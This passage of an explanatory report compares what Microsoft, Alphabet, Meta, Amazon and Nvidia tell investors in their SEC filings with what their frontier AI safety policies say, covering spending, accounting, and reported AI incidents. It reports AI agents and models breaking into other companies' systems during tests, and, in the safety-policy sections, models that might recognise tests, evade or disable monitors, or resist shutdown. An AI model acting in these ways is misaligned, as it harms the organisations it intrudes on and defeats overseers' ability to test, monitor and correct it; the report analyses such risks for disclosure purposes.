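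Microsoft could also lose a product and some of its cloud revenue if a safety failure led OpenAI to withdraw a model, or a government to restrict one. On page 16 of the 10-K, Microsoft says that its AI strategy depends partly on partners' models, that losing access to them could make its products less competitive, and that some of these partners are large Azure customers. It attributes possible changes in these relationships to contracts, strategy and shortages of computing capacity, and doesn't mention safety.

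### What Alphabet updated

Alphabet, by contrast, refers readers of its 10-Qs to the risk factors in its latest 10-K and lists only the material changes. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March gives Item 1A no more than two pages. It was filed on April 30, before the May test in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems, so it could not have covered the test.

The next update, on pages 58 to 61 of Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June, appeared in July. It contains five headed risk factors: three on raising money or returning it to shareholders, one on privacy law, and one on investment in new products. The emphasis on money is understandable, because in June Alphabet set up a programme to sell up to $40 billion of new shares and sold another $10 billion of shares to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company.

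Alphabet refers to harm from AI in only two places. The first is a sentence it has used in some form since 2018, which says that new products, including those using AI, "raise ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges". The second, in the privacy risk factor, says that the use of AI increases the risk of "inadvertent disclosure" of confidential information or personal data. This is more specific, but Alphabet moves straight on to the investigations and enforcement that might follow. Item 1A does not contain the words "Gemini" or "misuse", and it uses "agents" only for the brokers who will sell the new shares.

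The update does not include the separate AI risk factor from the February 10-K, which implies that Alphabet saw no material change in it by July.

### Four events and the filings that followed

The table lists four events alongside the next relevant filing. A dash marks a filing outside the comparison, so it doesn't mean the company said nothing.

| Incident | Public disclosure | Next filing | What the company wrote there |
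|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 16, by Hugging Face; OpenAI published its report on August 26 | Microsoft's 10-K, July 29 | No mention of Hugging Face between page 14 and the end of the AI risk factor; OpenAI named as a partner |
| The same attack, for Nvidia as buyer of Hugging Face | Nvidia confirmed the purchase on September 3 | Nvidia's 10-Q for the quarter to October, due by early December | — |
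| A Meta model hacked another company during a test | August 2026 | Meta's 10-Q for the quarter to September, due by early November | — |
| A Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May | September 2026 | Alphabet's 10-Q for the quarter to September, out by October 29 | Commitments of $1.08 trillion, according to the trade press; risk factors outside the comparison |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated AI labs | September 30, 2026 | 10-Qs of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta for the quarter to September | — |

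The Gemini case shows how much the date of disclosure matters. Insider Monkey's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Faces Gemini Security Questions* (2026) refers to a Reuters report of September 18, about four months after the test. Alphabet published its July 10-Q between the test and the report, and that filing didn't mention the test.

Press coverage of Alphabet's next quarterly report focused on money. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) highlighted the $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run beyond 2031. *Google podcenil rizika AI, akcie jeho domovské firmy rekordně oslabily*, a Czech article from ČT24 citing Bloomberg, described financial risks from AI revealed in the report, including about $98.5 billion that Alphabet might have to pay in certain circumstances, $23 billion more than a quarter earlier. The focus on these figures does not show that Alphabet left the Gemini test out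 of its risk factors.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.29 percent in a day after those results, wiping out almost half a trillion dollars of market value. ČT24 called it the largest fall in the company's history. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* attributed the selling to disappointing profit, slower advertising growth and heavy spending on AI. On the day of the results, Alphabet also announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities that it would at first offer only to a "subset of trusted cyber defenders". The restriction suggests that Alphabet took misuse of the model seriously, but the coverage did not cite misuse as one of investors' worries.

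### When silence is lawful

Since a 10-Q has to cover only material changes in risk, an AI incident can go unmentioned for several legitimate reasons.

The incident may be too small to be material, even if a break-in during a test seriously damages the company broken into. Or existing wording may already cover it. Alphabet could cite the statement in its February 10-K that it might not find every AI problem before it arises, and Microsoft could cite the phrase "unintended consequences". Companies need to change broad warnings less often, which gives them another reason to keep the warnings vague.

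Managers may also have filed without knowing about the incident or understanding it. A test may have looked routine until somebody checked the logs. When Microsoft filed in July, OpenAI may not yet have told it what the agents had done.

A separate SEC rule requires companies to report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule covers attacks that endanger the company's own systems or information. If a company's model breaks into someone else's network, the victim may have to file a report while the developer does not. The SEC wrote the rule with listed companies in mind as targets, but in the Meta and Gemini tests a listed company's model was the intruder.

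Reuters reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Companies usually do not have to list an investigation until it becomes a legal proceeding, and many investigations end without a penalty. A company that has received no request for information may have nothing to report. Alphabet had already told investors in February that it faced claims, investigations and other proceedings on subjects including AI, so it could argue that one more was not a material change.

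None of these reasons protects a company that knows of a material event and still describes it as only a possibility, as shareholders accused Alphabet of doing over Google+. The July 2026 report is similar in some ways. The test took place after the 10-K, and Alphabet referred investors back to the 10-K's risk factors without updating the one on AI. Whether the similarity goes further depends on when Alphabet's managers learned that Gemini had entered the three companies' systems, and on whether a reasonable investor would have cared.

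## AI in the management discussion, 2022 to 2026

In the management discussion (Item 7), the companies describe AI mostly as a cost and a source of sales. They explain what they spent on data centres, how that affected profit, and whether customers are buying enough computing power to pay for it. In their latest annual reports, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia do not mention AI safety testing, AI incidents, releases delayed for safety reasons or harm from AI to other people in Item 7.

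Companies usually compare two years in the management discussion (Item 7) and refer readers to older reports for earlier years. The figures below come from the latest reports, so most cover 2024 to mid-2026. They do not show how the companies wrote about AI in the management discussions for 2022 and 2023. Meta's figures come mainly from its results announcement of January 28, 2026, so the search for safety issues does not cover Meta.

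### Capital spending, depreciation and margins

Capital spending pays for things a company will use for years, such as buildings and servers. The company counts part of the cost as an expense each year, called depreciation, so the spending reduces profit gradually. The table gives the changes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta (2026), Amazon and Nvidia reported.

| Company | Years compared | Capital spending | Depreciation | Margin |
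|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Up by $51.4 billion | No total in Item 7 | Gross margin on cloud services fell to 66% |
| Alphabet | 2024 and 2025 | $52.5 billion to $91.4 billion | $15.3 billion to $21.1 billion | Operating margin stayed at 32% |
| Meta | 2024 and 2025 | $39.2 billion to $72.2 billion | $15.5 billion to $18.6 billion, with amortisation | Operating margin fell from 42% to 41% |
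| Amazon | 2024 and 2025 | $77.7 billion to $128.3 billion | No total in Item 7 | Operating margin of Amazon Web Services (AWS) fell from about 37% to 35% |
| Nvidia | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | $3.4 billion to $6.1 billion | No total in Item 7 | Gross margin fell from 75.0% to 71.1% |

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together reported about $292 billion of capital spending in 2025, up from $169 billion in 2024. The companies define capital spending slightly differently. Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example, and Meta's includes repayments on some leases. Nvidia spends far less because its customers build the data centres.

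Depreciation lags behind spending. Alphabet starts to depreciate a building or server only when it is ready for use, which can be years after the purchase. In 2025 its capital spending rose by 74 percent and its depreciation by 38 percent, so much of the cost has not yet been deducted from its profits. Alphabet also tells investors that AI products need more computing power than its older ones, and that it may earn money from them differently, which could affect its margins.

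Microsoft is more direct about the effect. In its 10-K for fiscal 2026, filed on July 29, 2026, it says that spending on cloud and AI infrastructure and on devices "will continue to increase our operating costs and may decrease our operating margins". In the segment that includes Azure, the cost of revenue grew by 44 percent and revenue by 30 percent, and Microsoft attributes the higher cost to AI infrastructure. But its overall operating margin rose from about 46 to 47 percent because its other costs grew more slowly.

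For 2026, Meta expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion, with a midpoint 73 percent above the 2025 figure. It repeated the range in Item 7 of its 10-K the next day and tied the spending to its AI efforts and core business. Meta also expected total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion, with infrastructure causing most of the increase, but still forecast a higher operating profit than in 2025. Alphabet and Amazon gave no amounts for 2026 in their management discussions. Alphabet said its investment would "significantly increase", and Amazon said it expected an increase.

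In 2025, Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left from running the business after capital spending) fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion, although operating profit rose from $68.6 billion to $80.0 billion.

### Leases, energy and demand for computing

Companies also commit to payments that haven't yet become expenses. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft owed $443.5 billion on leases over the coming years, including interest. It had a further $194.1 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for data centres, and $34.6 billion of construction commitments. With its debts, the total came to $743.8 billion, more than twice its annual revenue.

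At the end of 2025, Alphabet had signed leases worth $58.5 billion that had not yet started, mainly for data centres. It had another $149.1 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations. The trade press reported $1.08 trillion for September 2026, but that figure may cover more kinds of commitment. In January 2026, Alphabet signed a power contract under which it expects to pay $9.9 billion between 2027 and 2047. If the project does not meet certain conditions, Alphabet would instead make a one-time payment of about $3.5 billion and take over the power plant.

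These commitments make sense only if demand continues. Microsoft reports that business customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future revenue by June 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That figure covers all its commercial products, including office software, so it overstates the demand for AI alone.

Nvidia says its customers need data centres, energy and capital, and that a shortage of any of them could reduce its sales. It says that expanding energy capacity takes years and that smaller companies may struggle to borrow. Nvidia also supports some of the demand for its products. In fiscal 2026 it invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that buy its products, and guaranteed $3.5 billion of data-centre costs for young companies. If those developers failed, Nvidia could lose its investments in them as well as their business.

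### How Amazon's server assumption changed its profit

The clearest link between AI and profit is in Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, in Item 8. From January 1, 2025, Amazon assumed that some of its servers and networking equipment would last five years instead of six. It attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". New AI chips can make older servers uneconomic while they still work.

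Suppose Amazon bought a server for $6,000 on January 1, 2024. Over a six-year life, it would record an expense of $1,000 each year. When it shortens the life to five years after the first year, it must spread the remaining $5,000 over four more years instead of five, so the annual expense rises to $1,250.

| Assumed life | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
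| Cut to five years from 2025 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $0 |

The total is $6,000 either way. Amazon paid for the server in 2024, so the new assumption changes only when that cost reduces profit.

The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's 2025 expenses across all the equipment affected. After the resulting tax savings, it reduced net income by $1.0 billion, or 10 cents a share. Most of the effect was in AWS. The extra expense was less than 2 percent of Amazon's operating profit, yet the company disclosed the cause, the amount and the effect per share.

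A year earlier, Amazon had lengthened the assumed life of its servers from five years to six. Its partial reversal of that decision suggests how hard it is to predict how long AI equipment will stay useful. Amazon doesn't discuss the change in Item 7, where it attributes the rise in technology and infrastructure costs mainly to infrastructure spending, "including depreciation and amortization".

These reports do not yet show large impairments (reductions in the recorded value of assets) of the equipment. Microsoft attributes its impairments to its Xbox business, and Amazon attributes its own mainly to physical stores.

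### Gains and losses on OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has affected its profit more than Amazon's assumption about its servers affected Amazon's. Microsoft reports that the stake reduced its net income by $1.1 billion in fiscal 2024 and $3.6 billion in fiscal 2025, then increased it by $5.0 billion in fiscal 2026. This lowered earnings per share by 15 cents in the first year and 49 cents in the second, and raised them by 67 cents in the third.

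Microsoft says the gain came mainly from OpenAI's reorganisation of its ownership. Accounting rules can require an investor to record a gain when a company sells new shares to others at a high price, because the investor then owns a smaller percentage of a company that is worth more on paper. The gain therefore does not mean that OpenAI had become profitable. Microsoft's net income grew by 31 percent in fiscal 2026, or 22 percent without the OpenAI gains and losses.

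By the end of 2025, Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and valued its holdings at about $60.6 billion. It recorded about $12.8 billion of gains on them in its 2025 income and expected about $15 billion more in the first quarter of 2026. Investors in Amazon or Microsoft therefore have money at stake in how an AI developer manages its most capable models. If OpenAI delayed a model because it was unsafe, any effect on OpenAI's results would be included in a single line of Microsoft's accounts, and investors could not separate it from the rest.

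### What export limits cost Nvidia

In its 10-K filed in February 2026, Nvidia describes what followed its $4.5 billion charge on the H20 chip. In August 2025 the US government granted licences for some H20 sales to China, which brought in about $60 million. In February 2026 the government also licensed small amounts of the H200, a more powerful chip. Nvidia had earned nothing from that licence when it filed, and it did not know whether China would allow the imports. Each chip must also pass an inspection in the United States, which makes it subject to a 25 percent tariff.

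The charge was about 2.1 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the year, while gross margin fell by 3.9 percentage points. This does not mean that export limits caused half of the fall, because Nvidia writes down some inventory every year. After adjusting for written-down stock that it later sold, inventory provisions reduced gross margin by 2.6 points in fiscal 2026 and 2.3 points the year before. Nvidia also attributes the lower margin to its move from selling Hopper systems to selling complete Blackwell data-centre systems.

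Nvidia does not say in Item 7 how much it would have sold to China without the export limits. Accounts do not include lost sales, and estimating them would require guesses about prices, competitors and Chinese policy.

The discussion also leaves out why the government imposed the limits. In its risk factors, Nvidia connects such restrictions with concern about the misuse of AI, but in Item 7 it describes them only in terms of a licence, a tariff and a loss.

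### The search for safety matters

The words "safety", "misuse", "incident" and "harm" do not appear in Item 7 of Alphabet's or Amazon's report for 2025, or of Nvidia's for fiscal 2026. They also do not appear in Item 7 of Microsoft's report for fiscal 2026, up to the closing statement on page 48. The next table gives the closest wording on each subject.

| Subject | Closest wording |
|---|---|
| Cost of safety testing | Microsoft refers to "coding and testing" when it explains how it accounts for software; Nvidia counts testing among the costs of making chips |
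| AI incidents | None |
| Releases delayed for safety reasons | Nvidia says that the complexity of new products has delayed production |
| Harm to other people | Alphabet lists personal injury and consumer protection among the subjects of claims against it |

None of this wording is about the dangers of AI. Microsoft refers to testing to describe the point when software is nearly finished and the accounting for it changes. Alphabet leaves AI out of its list of claims in Item 7 but includes it in the similar list in the same report's risk factors. Nvidia mentions downloadable AI models only because developers might run them on competitors' equipment.

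Microsoft comes closest to discussing AI risk in its two uses of the word "responsibly". It says that it makes AI available responsibly and that it shares with OpenAI a vision of advancing AI responsibly. It doesn't say what acting responsibly costs or how well it is working. Earlier in the same 10-K, in the risk factors, Microsoft told investors that its AI products had already had unintended consequences.

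### Why unmeasured risks stay out of Item 7

In Item 7, managers mostly explain changes in the accounts, and safety work rarely changes a total enough to need explaining. If Microsoft paid 500 people $400,000 each to test its models for dangerous abilities, the $200 million total would be about 0.6 percent of its $35.6 billion research and development expense. Microsoft explains a $3.1 billion increase in that expense in one sentence, listing computing capacity, AI talent, data and its Xbox business. Alphabet reports a $16.8 billion loss on central activities, which it attributes mainly to shared AI research and development. That loss probably includes the cost of testing Gemini, which investors can't see.

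The cost of a delay is even harder to find, because the accounts do not record lost sales, whether from a postponed model or from chips Nvidia could not sell in China. They also do not show the losses avoided when testing prevents an accident.

Even so, Item 303 covers known uncertainties without a figure, and Nvidia disclosed one when it wrote that it did not know whether China would allow the H200 into the country. A company that knew a regulator might block one of its models could say so just as plainly. The lack of a figure is therefore a weak excuse for omitting a specific risk that managers know about.

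Amazon gives investors a figure for the risk of unsold stock but not for the effects of AI. It says that each additional 1 percent it set aside against unsold stock would raise its costs by about $405 million. It describes AI's effects on its results as "difficult to predict, isolate, and quantify", in a sentence that also covers inflation, tariffs and world politics. It then mentions customer demand, forecasting, expenses and the benefits of new technology, which are all commercial matters.

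Harm from AI could still appear in Item 7 through a lawsuit. Alphabet records a liability when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. At the end of 2025, it had set aside $15.6 billion for fines and settlements, mostly for fines from the European Commission. Investors might not be able to tell whether such a total includes an AI case. Microsoft attributes a $733 million rise in its administrative costs in fiscal 2026 partly to "higher legal expenses", but doesn't say in Item 7 what the cases were about.

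## What the same companies say about severe risks in their safety policies

Microsoft, Google DeepMind (Alphabet's main AI laboratory), Meta and Amazon discuss AI dangers at length in documents not written for investors. Each has published a frontier safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do if one of its models reaches them. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their time.) These frameworks cover biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and, in most cases, AI systems that people can no longer control.

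### From a warning about extinction to written promises

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories from Google DeepMind included its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, its co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The chief executives of the five listed companies did not sign, and the best-known signatories included no executive of Meta, Amazon or Nvidia.

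A signature does not commit the signer's employer. Two months later, Microsoft filed its 10-K for fiscal 2023, whose AI risk factor does not contain the word "catastrophic."

The companies made promises in their own names a year later. Around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon were among the sixteen, and Nvidia joined later. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that point.

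By December 2025 all five companies had published a policy of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models. The table shows the versions compared here. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, except for Meta, where it means only chemical and biological weapons.

| Company | Document | Dangers named | If a model reaches a threshold |
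|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2026 (first version February 2025) | Weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy; also loss of control and manipulation, without thresholds | Further review and safeguards; a pause if they are not enough |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 (first version May 2024) | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control | Release only after reviewers accept the remaining risk |
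| Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Version 2, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| Amazon | *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, undated, published by March 2025 | Weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research | No public release without safeguards |

Nvidia's nearest equivalent is its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which METR (2025) listed in March of that year. The detailed comparison below includes only the other four companies, because rules for Nvidia's own models cannot cover most of what its customers do with its chips.

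### How much help is too much

All four companies worry that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they set different thresholds for that risk. Amazon has a single threshold, which a model crosses if it could guide a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, beyond what that person could manage with a search engine or other public tools.

Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical. A model is medium if it gives a trained expert some help with a known weapon, and Microsoft may release it under its ordinary rules. A model is high if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with, for example, a general science education, or if it helps an expert with a new weapon. A model that made a science graduate much more capable but not reliably successful would trigger Microsoft's extra safeguards but might not trigger Amazon's.

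Google DeepMind asks whether AI help for people with low or medium resources would add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of very many deaths can count. In April 2026 the company added a lower level, called a tracked capability level, for weapons attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". It announced the change in an update to an older blog post (Google DeepMind, 2025).

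Meta's framework starts with the catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent and works back to their possible causes. It covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. The last condition excludes harm that builds up slowly, which Meta says it handles through other safety processes. A chatbot that gradually isolated its users is probably one example. The risk factors in the 10-Ks are broader in this respect, because Item 105 covers slow losses as well as sudden ones.

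The catastrophic cyberattack outcomes in Meta's safety policy involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". One is mass fraud, in which AI runs thousands of fake accounts and launders the proceeds. Meta lists spear phishing at massive scale among the abilities that could lead to this outcome. It had also added spear phishing to a list of improper uses in its 10-K for 2024, without indicating that enough of it could be catastrophic.

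A word search can mislead in these documents too, because the companies use different terms. Meta writes "catastrophic" throughout, and Google DeepMind mostly writes "severe". Microsoft's framework refers to national security and "at-scale public safety risks" and never uses the words "catastrophic" or "extinction". The absence of "catastrophic" from a Microsoft risk factor may therefore partly reflect the company's house style.

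### Automated research and loss of control

The companies treat an AI system that does AI research as dangerous because it could produce other dangerous systems faster than people can test them. Amazon sets its threshold at a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models posing severe risks. Google DeepMind has two levels, one for AI that has substantially accelerated progress and one for AI that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It says unrestricted access to a model at the second level "could be catastrophic" if nobody could defend against the rapidly improving systems that followed.

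Microsoft's framework covers research under "advanced autonomy". A model is high risk in this category if it can do several days of general human work and recover from complicated errors, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Customers also want these abilities in an agent. Microsoft's 10-Ks present agents mainly as products that will bring in revenue, while the framework requires further review and safeguards once an agent's model is capable enough.

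Meta is the most explicit about loss of control. It defines this as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI that could seriously affect the real world, and have no practical way to regain that power. It doesn't list the disasters that might follow, because it thinks many are unforeseeable. It says in a footnote that it assumes catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize", although the same document opens with its aim of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone.

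Since Meta cannot measure an unforeseeable disaster, it measures two kinds of control it has now: testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards. Testing would fail if a model recognised that it was being tested and behaved well only until release. Monitoring would fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

Google DeepMind had already addressed models that might resist being shut down in version 3.0 of its safety policy, published in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 sets a level for a model's stealth and situational awareness, meaning its ability to get around basic oversight and work out details of its own situation. A model reaches that level when, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The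 company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside Google.

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list in February 2026 but set no thresholds for either. It says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the framework's changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". The addition shows that Microsoft regards loss of control as a serious possibility, but a reader cannot yet tell what test result would stop a release. None of Amazon's three thresholds concerns a model that deceives people or escapes their control.

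### What the promises allow

Microsoft makes the broadest promise. If it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards improve. Amazon promises only not to deploy a model with such a risk, so it could keep developing one that had crossed a threshold. Amazon made a similar commitment to use safeguards before deployment in its submission to the OECD's voluntary *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

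Meta restricts the release of models it classes as high risk. It classes a model as critical when even continued development could contribute to a catastrophe, and it will then proceed only if the risks are "within acceptable levels". For critical models, it also promises to protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) as far as is "commercially practicable". The equivalent promise for high-risk models lacks that qualification, which is odd because critical models are more dangerous.

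Google DeepMind lets its reviewers consider what competitors have already released. If a rival sells a model that gives equally good help with weapons and has weaker safeguards, the reviewers could approve Google's model because it would add little danger when a criminal could use the rival's instead. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of this problem when it says that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them.

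Microsoft's framework is narrower in one way than its AI risk factor, which covers poor practices by "Microsoft or third parties". The framework governs frontier models that Microsoft develops itself. It also requires an initial assessment when Microsoft retrains another company's model with more than a third of the computing power used to build it. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells without such retraining appears to fall outside these rules, although Microsoft's more general AI policies still apply.

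### A Meta model reaches a threshold

Meta announced version 2 of its framework together with a new model, Muse Spark, whose launch Fortune (2026) reported on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high risk before safeguards because it could have contributed substantially to a chemical or biological catastrophe. After safeguards, the report judged the remaining risk of using the model in Meta's own assistant acceptable.

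The next version also reached the threshold. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, keeps the high rating for chemical and biological weapons and adds cyberattack. Meta first says it "cannot rule out" that level of cyberattack risk, but later in the report writes that the model demonstrated such capabilities. The score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose from 65.4 to 92.9 percent, though the model solved only 0.5 percent of the tasks on CyScenarioBench, a harder test. Meta then applied safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every category, and released the model to outside developers and its own users.

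Meta rated loss of control "moderate or lower" before safeguards, but the evidence for that rating is mixed. On a test of whether an AI agent acts against the organisation it works for, the score fell from 47.7 in the first version to 1.1, where lower is safer. But the score for situational awareness rose from 29.3 to 55.1. A model that is better at recognising its situation may also be better at recognising tests, which would make its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of safety. Meta warns about this scenario in its framework.

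A Meta model hacked another company during a test, in an incident disclosed in August 2026. This may not count as loss of control under Meta's definition, because staff may still have been able to stop the model. But it shows that a company can suffer real damage from someone else's AI agent even in incidents that fall well short of that definition.

### The two sets of wording side by side

The next table compares the frameworks with the closest wording in the risk factors. The 10-K entries come from Microsoft's report for fiscal 2026 (filed July 29, 2026), Alphabet's for 2025 (filed February 2026) and Meta's for 2024 (filed January 30, 2025). Most phrases in the last column are much broader than the danger beside them.

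| Danger | Company | Safety policy | Nearest wording in the 10-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Microsoft | "significant capability uplift" to someone developing such a weapon | "malicious actors" may misuse its products for "unlawful purposes" |
| | Google DeepMind / Alphabet | Help that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | "increased potential for misuse and abuse" |
| | Meta | "Proliferation" of known weapons to people with little skill | "activities that threaten people's safety or well-being" |
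| Cyberattack | Microsoft | "highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks", including on critical infrastructure | Attackers use AI to find flaws; cyber incidents can have "cascading impacts" |
| | Google DeepMind / Alphabet | Enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause severe harm | Attacks "increasingly use AI" |
| | Meta | "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | Third parties may use its models for "cybersecurity attacks" |
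| Automated AI research | Microsoft | AI that can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" | Human review of agents that act "autonomously" |
| | Google DeepMind / Alphabet | AI that can do the work of any Google team improving AI | "unintended consequences" |
| | Meta | New abilities appear faster than Meta can test them | "other complications" |
| Loss of control | Microsoft | A model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down | AI operating "in a manner inconsistent with" Microsoft's policies |
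| | Google DeepMind / Alphabet | A model "significantly undermining human control" | Alphabet may not find all "AI-related issues" |
| | Meta | People cannot regain the ability to direct or shut down AI | "other complications" |

The filings and safety policies are most similar on cyberattacks, which can also target the companies themselves. A successful attack on Microsoft or Alphabet would directly cost the company money, so the danger is easy to describe as a risk factor. The documents differ most on automated research, which appears in the filings only as a product or in very vague terms.

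Amazon's 10-K for 2025 links AI to litigation, regulation, public perception and security, each of which could cover part of its safety framework. Nvidia's risk factors discuss misuse more directly than most of the wording in the table, but describe it as a reason for governments to restrict sales.

### Biological weapons in Meta's two documents

Meta's case is the most useful to examine in full because a Meta model reached the threshold. One outcome in Meta's framework is that people with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. In Meta's scenario, a small group lacks the scientific ability to complete the work, and an AI model supplies it. The model would need graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material to people without training.

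Meta then tests for those abilities. It found that Muse Spark 1.1, with its safeguards off, could contribute substantially to this outcome and to one in which skilled groups obtain more destructive weapons. The framework allows release only after safeguards reduce the risk, so Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous questions and set up systems to detect people who keep asking them.

Meta also published a measure of how well the refusals work. As an illustration, the framework sets a minimum of 80 percent safe answers on BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could help someone make a biological weapon, and 40 percent for adversarial prompts, which try to trick the model. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7 percent. Meta keeps some of its other safeguards secret to stop attackers from planning around them, so outsiders have to take its final rating partly on trust.

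Meta's 10-K covers the same danger in half a sentence. Its list of what third parties might do with Meta's AI includes "other activities that threaten people's safety or well-being on- or offline", after defamation and cyberattacks and before the development of competing technologies. A shareholder reading this would not learn that the activities Meta has in mind include making weapons, that Meta tests whether its models can help make them, or that a bad result could prevent it from selling a product.

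Timing explains some of the difference. Meta filed its 10-K for 2024 more than a year before it released Muse Spark, so it could not have reported the result. Its 10-K for 2026, due in early 2027, will be its first annual report since one of the Muse Spark models reached the threshold.

Even without a test result, the promise to withhold an unsafe model exposes a company to financial loss. It may spend billions of dollars training a model and then earn nothing from it for months. Because that loss would fall on the company, Item 105 would not prevent the company from describing it. The company could do so in a risk factor without giving any technical details about weapons.

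### How the documents stay apart

Microsoft says in its 10-K that its corporate responsibility websites are not part of the report. Companies commonly exclude web pages because securities filings carry stricter legal duties. For example, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify a 10-K. The exclusion keeps a safety policy outside that certification, but a company can still face a fraud claim if investors relied on a misleading statement made outside the filing.

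The companies also write their safety policies and investor filings for different readers. Microsoft says it revised its framework after the EU completed its code of practice for general-purpose AI and after California and New York passed laws on frontier models. Microsoft promises to send reports to regulators and affected customers after serious incidents. The framework does not contain the words "investor" or "shareholder". Alphabet's 10-K names the same two state laws but does not mention the danger that prompted them.

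Even the word "material" means different things in safety policies and investor filings. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". In a 10-K, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A danger could be material to public safety but not, at least for a while, to investors, for example if the company quietly withdrew the model before anyone was hurt.

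Publication dates do not explain the gap at Alphabet or Microsoft. Google published its *Progress Report* (2026) in February 2026, the same month as Alphabet's 10-K. In the report, Google describes research on the risk of AI systems "becoming misaligned and deceiving human users" and says its browser agent must get a person's confirmation before making a payment or posting on social media. The word "agentic" does not appear in the 10-K's risk factors. Microsoft's transparency report covers reviews up to June 2026, when the company's fiscal year also ended. In it, Microsoft says agents can increase "the risk of loss of effective control". Microsoft's 10-K mentions agents in its risk factors, but the phrase "loss of control" does not appear between page 14 and the end of the AI risk factor.

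Information about these risks also reaches people senior to the engineers. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises the board on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. The term means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. A majority of a company's directors must sign its 10-K, so some of the directors who receive this advice probably sign Alphabet's. Amazon sends test results above a threshold to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.

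In its latest 10-K, from July 2026, Microsoft told investors that its AI products had sometimes operated "in a manner inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices". It did not explain what those policies require, so investors have to look outside the 10-K to find out.

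## The dispute over whether the filings say enough

Some shareholders want to know more about AI risks than the companies tell them in their 10-Ks. Since 2023 they have submitted proposals at annual meetings asking for reports on data, human rights and AI-generated misinformation. They gained new evidence for their argument on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

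### Proposals at shareholder meetings

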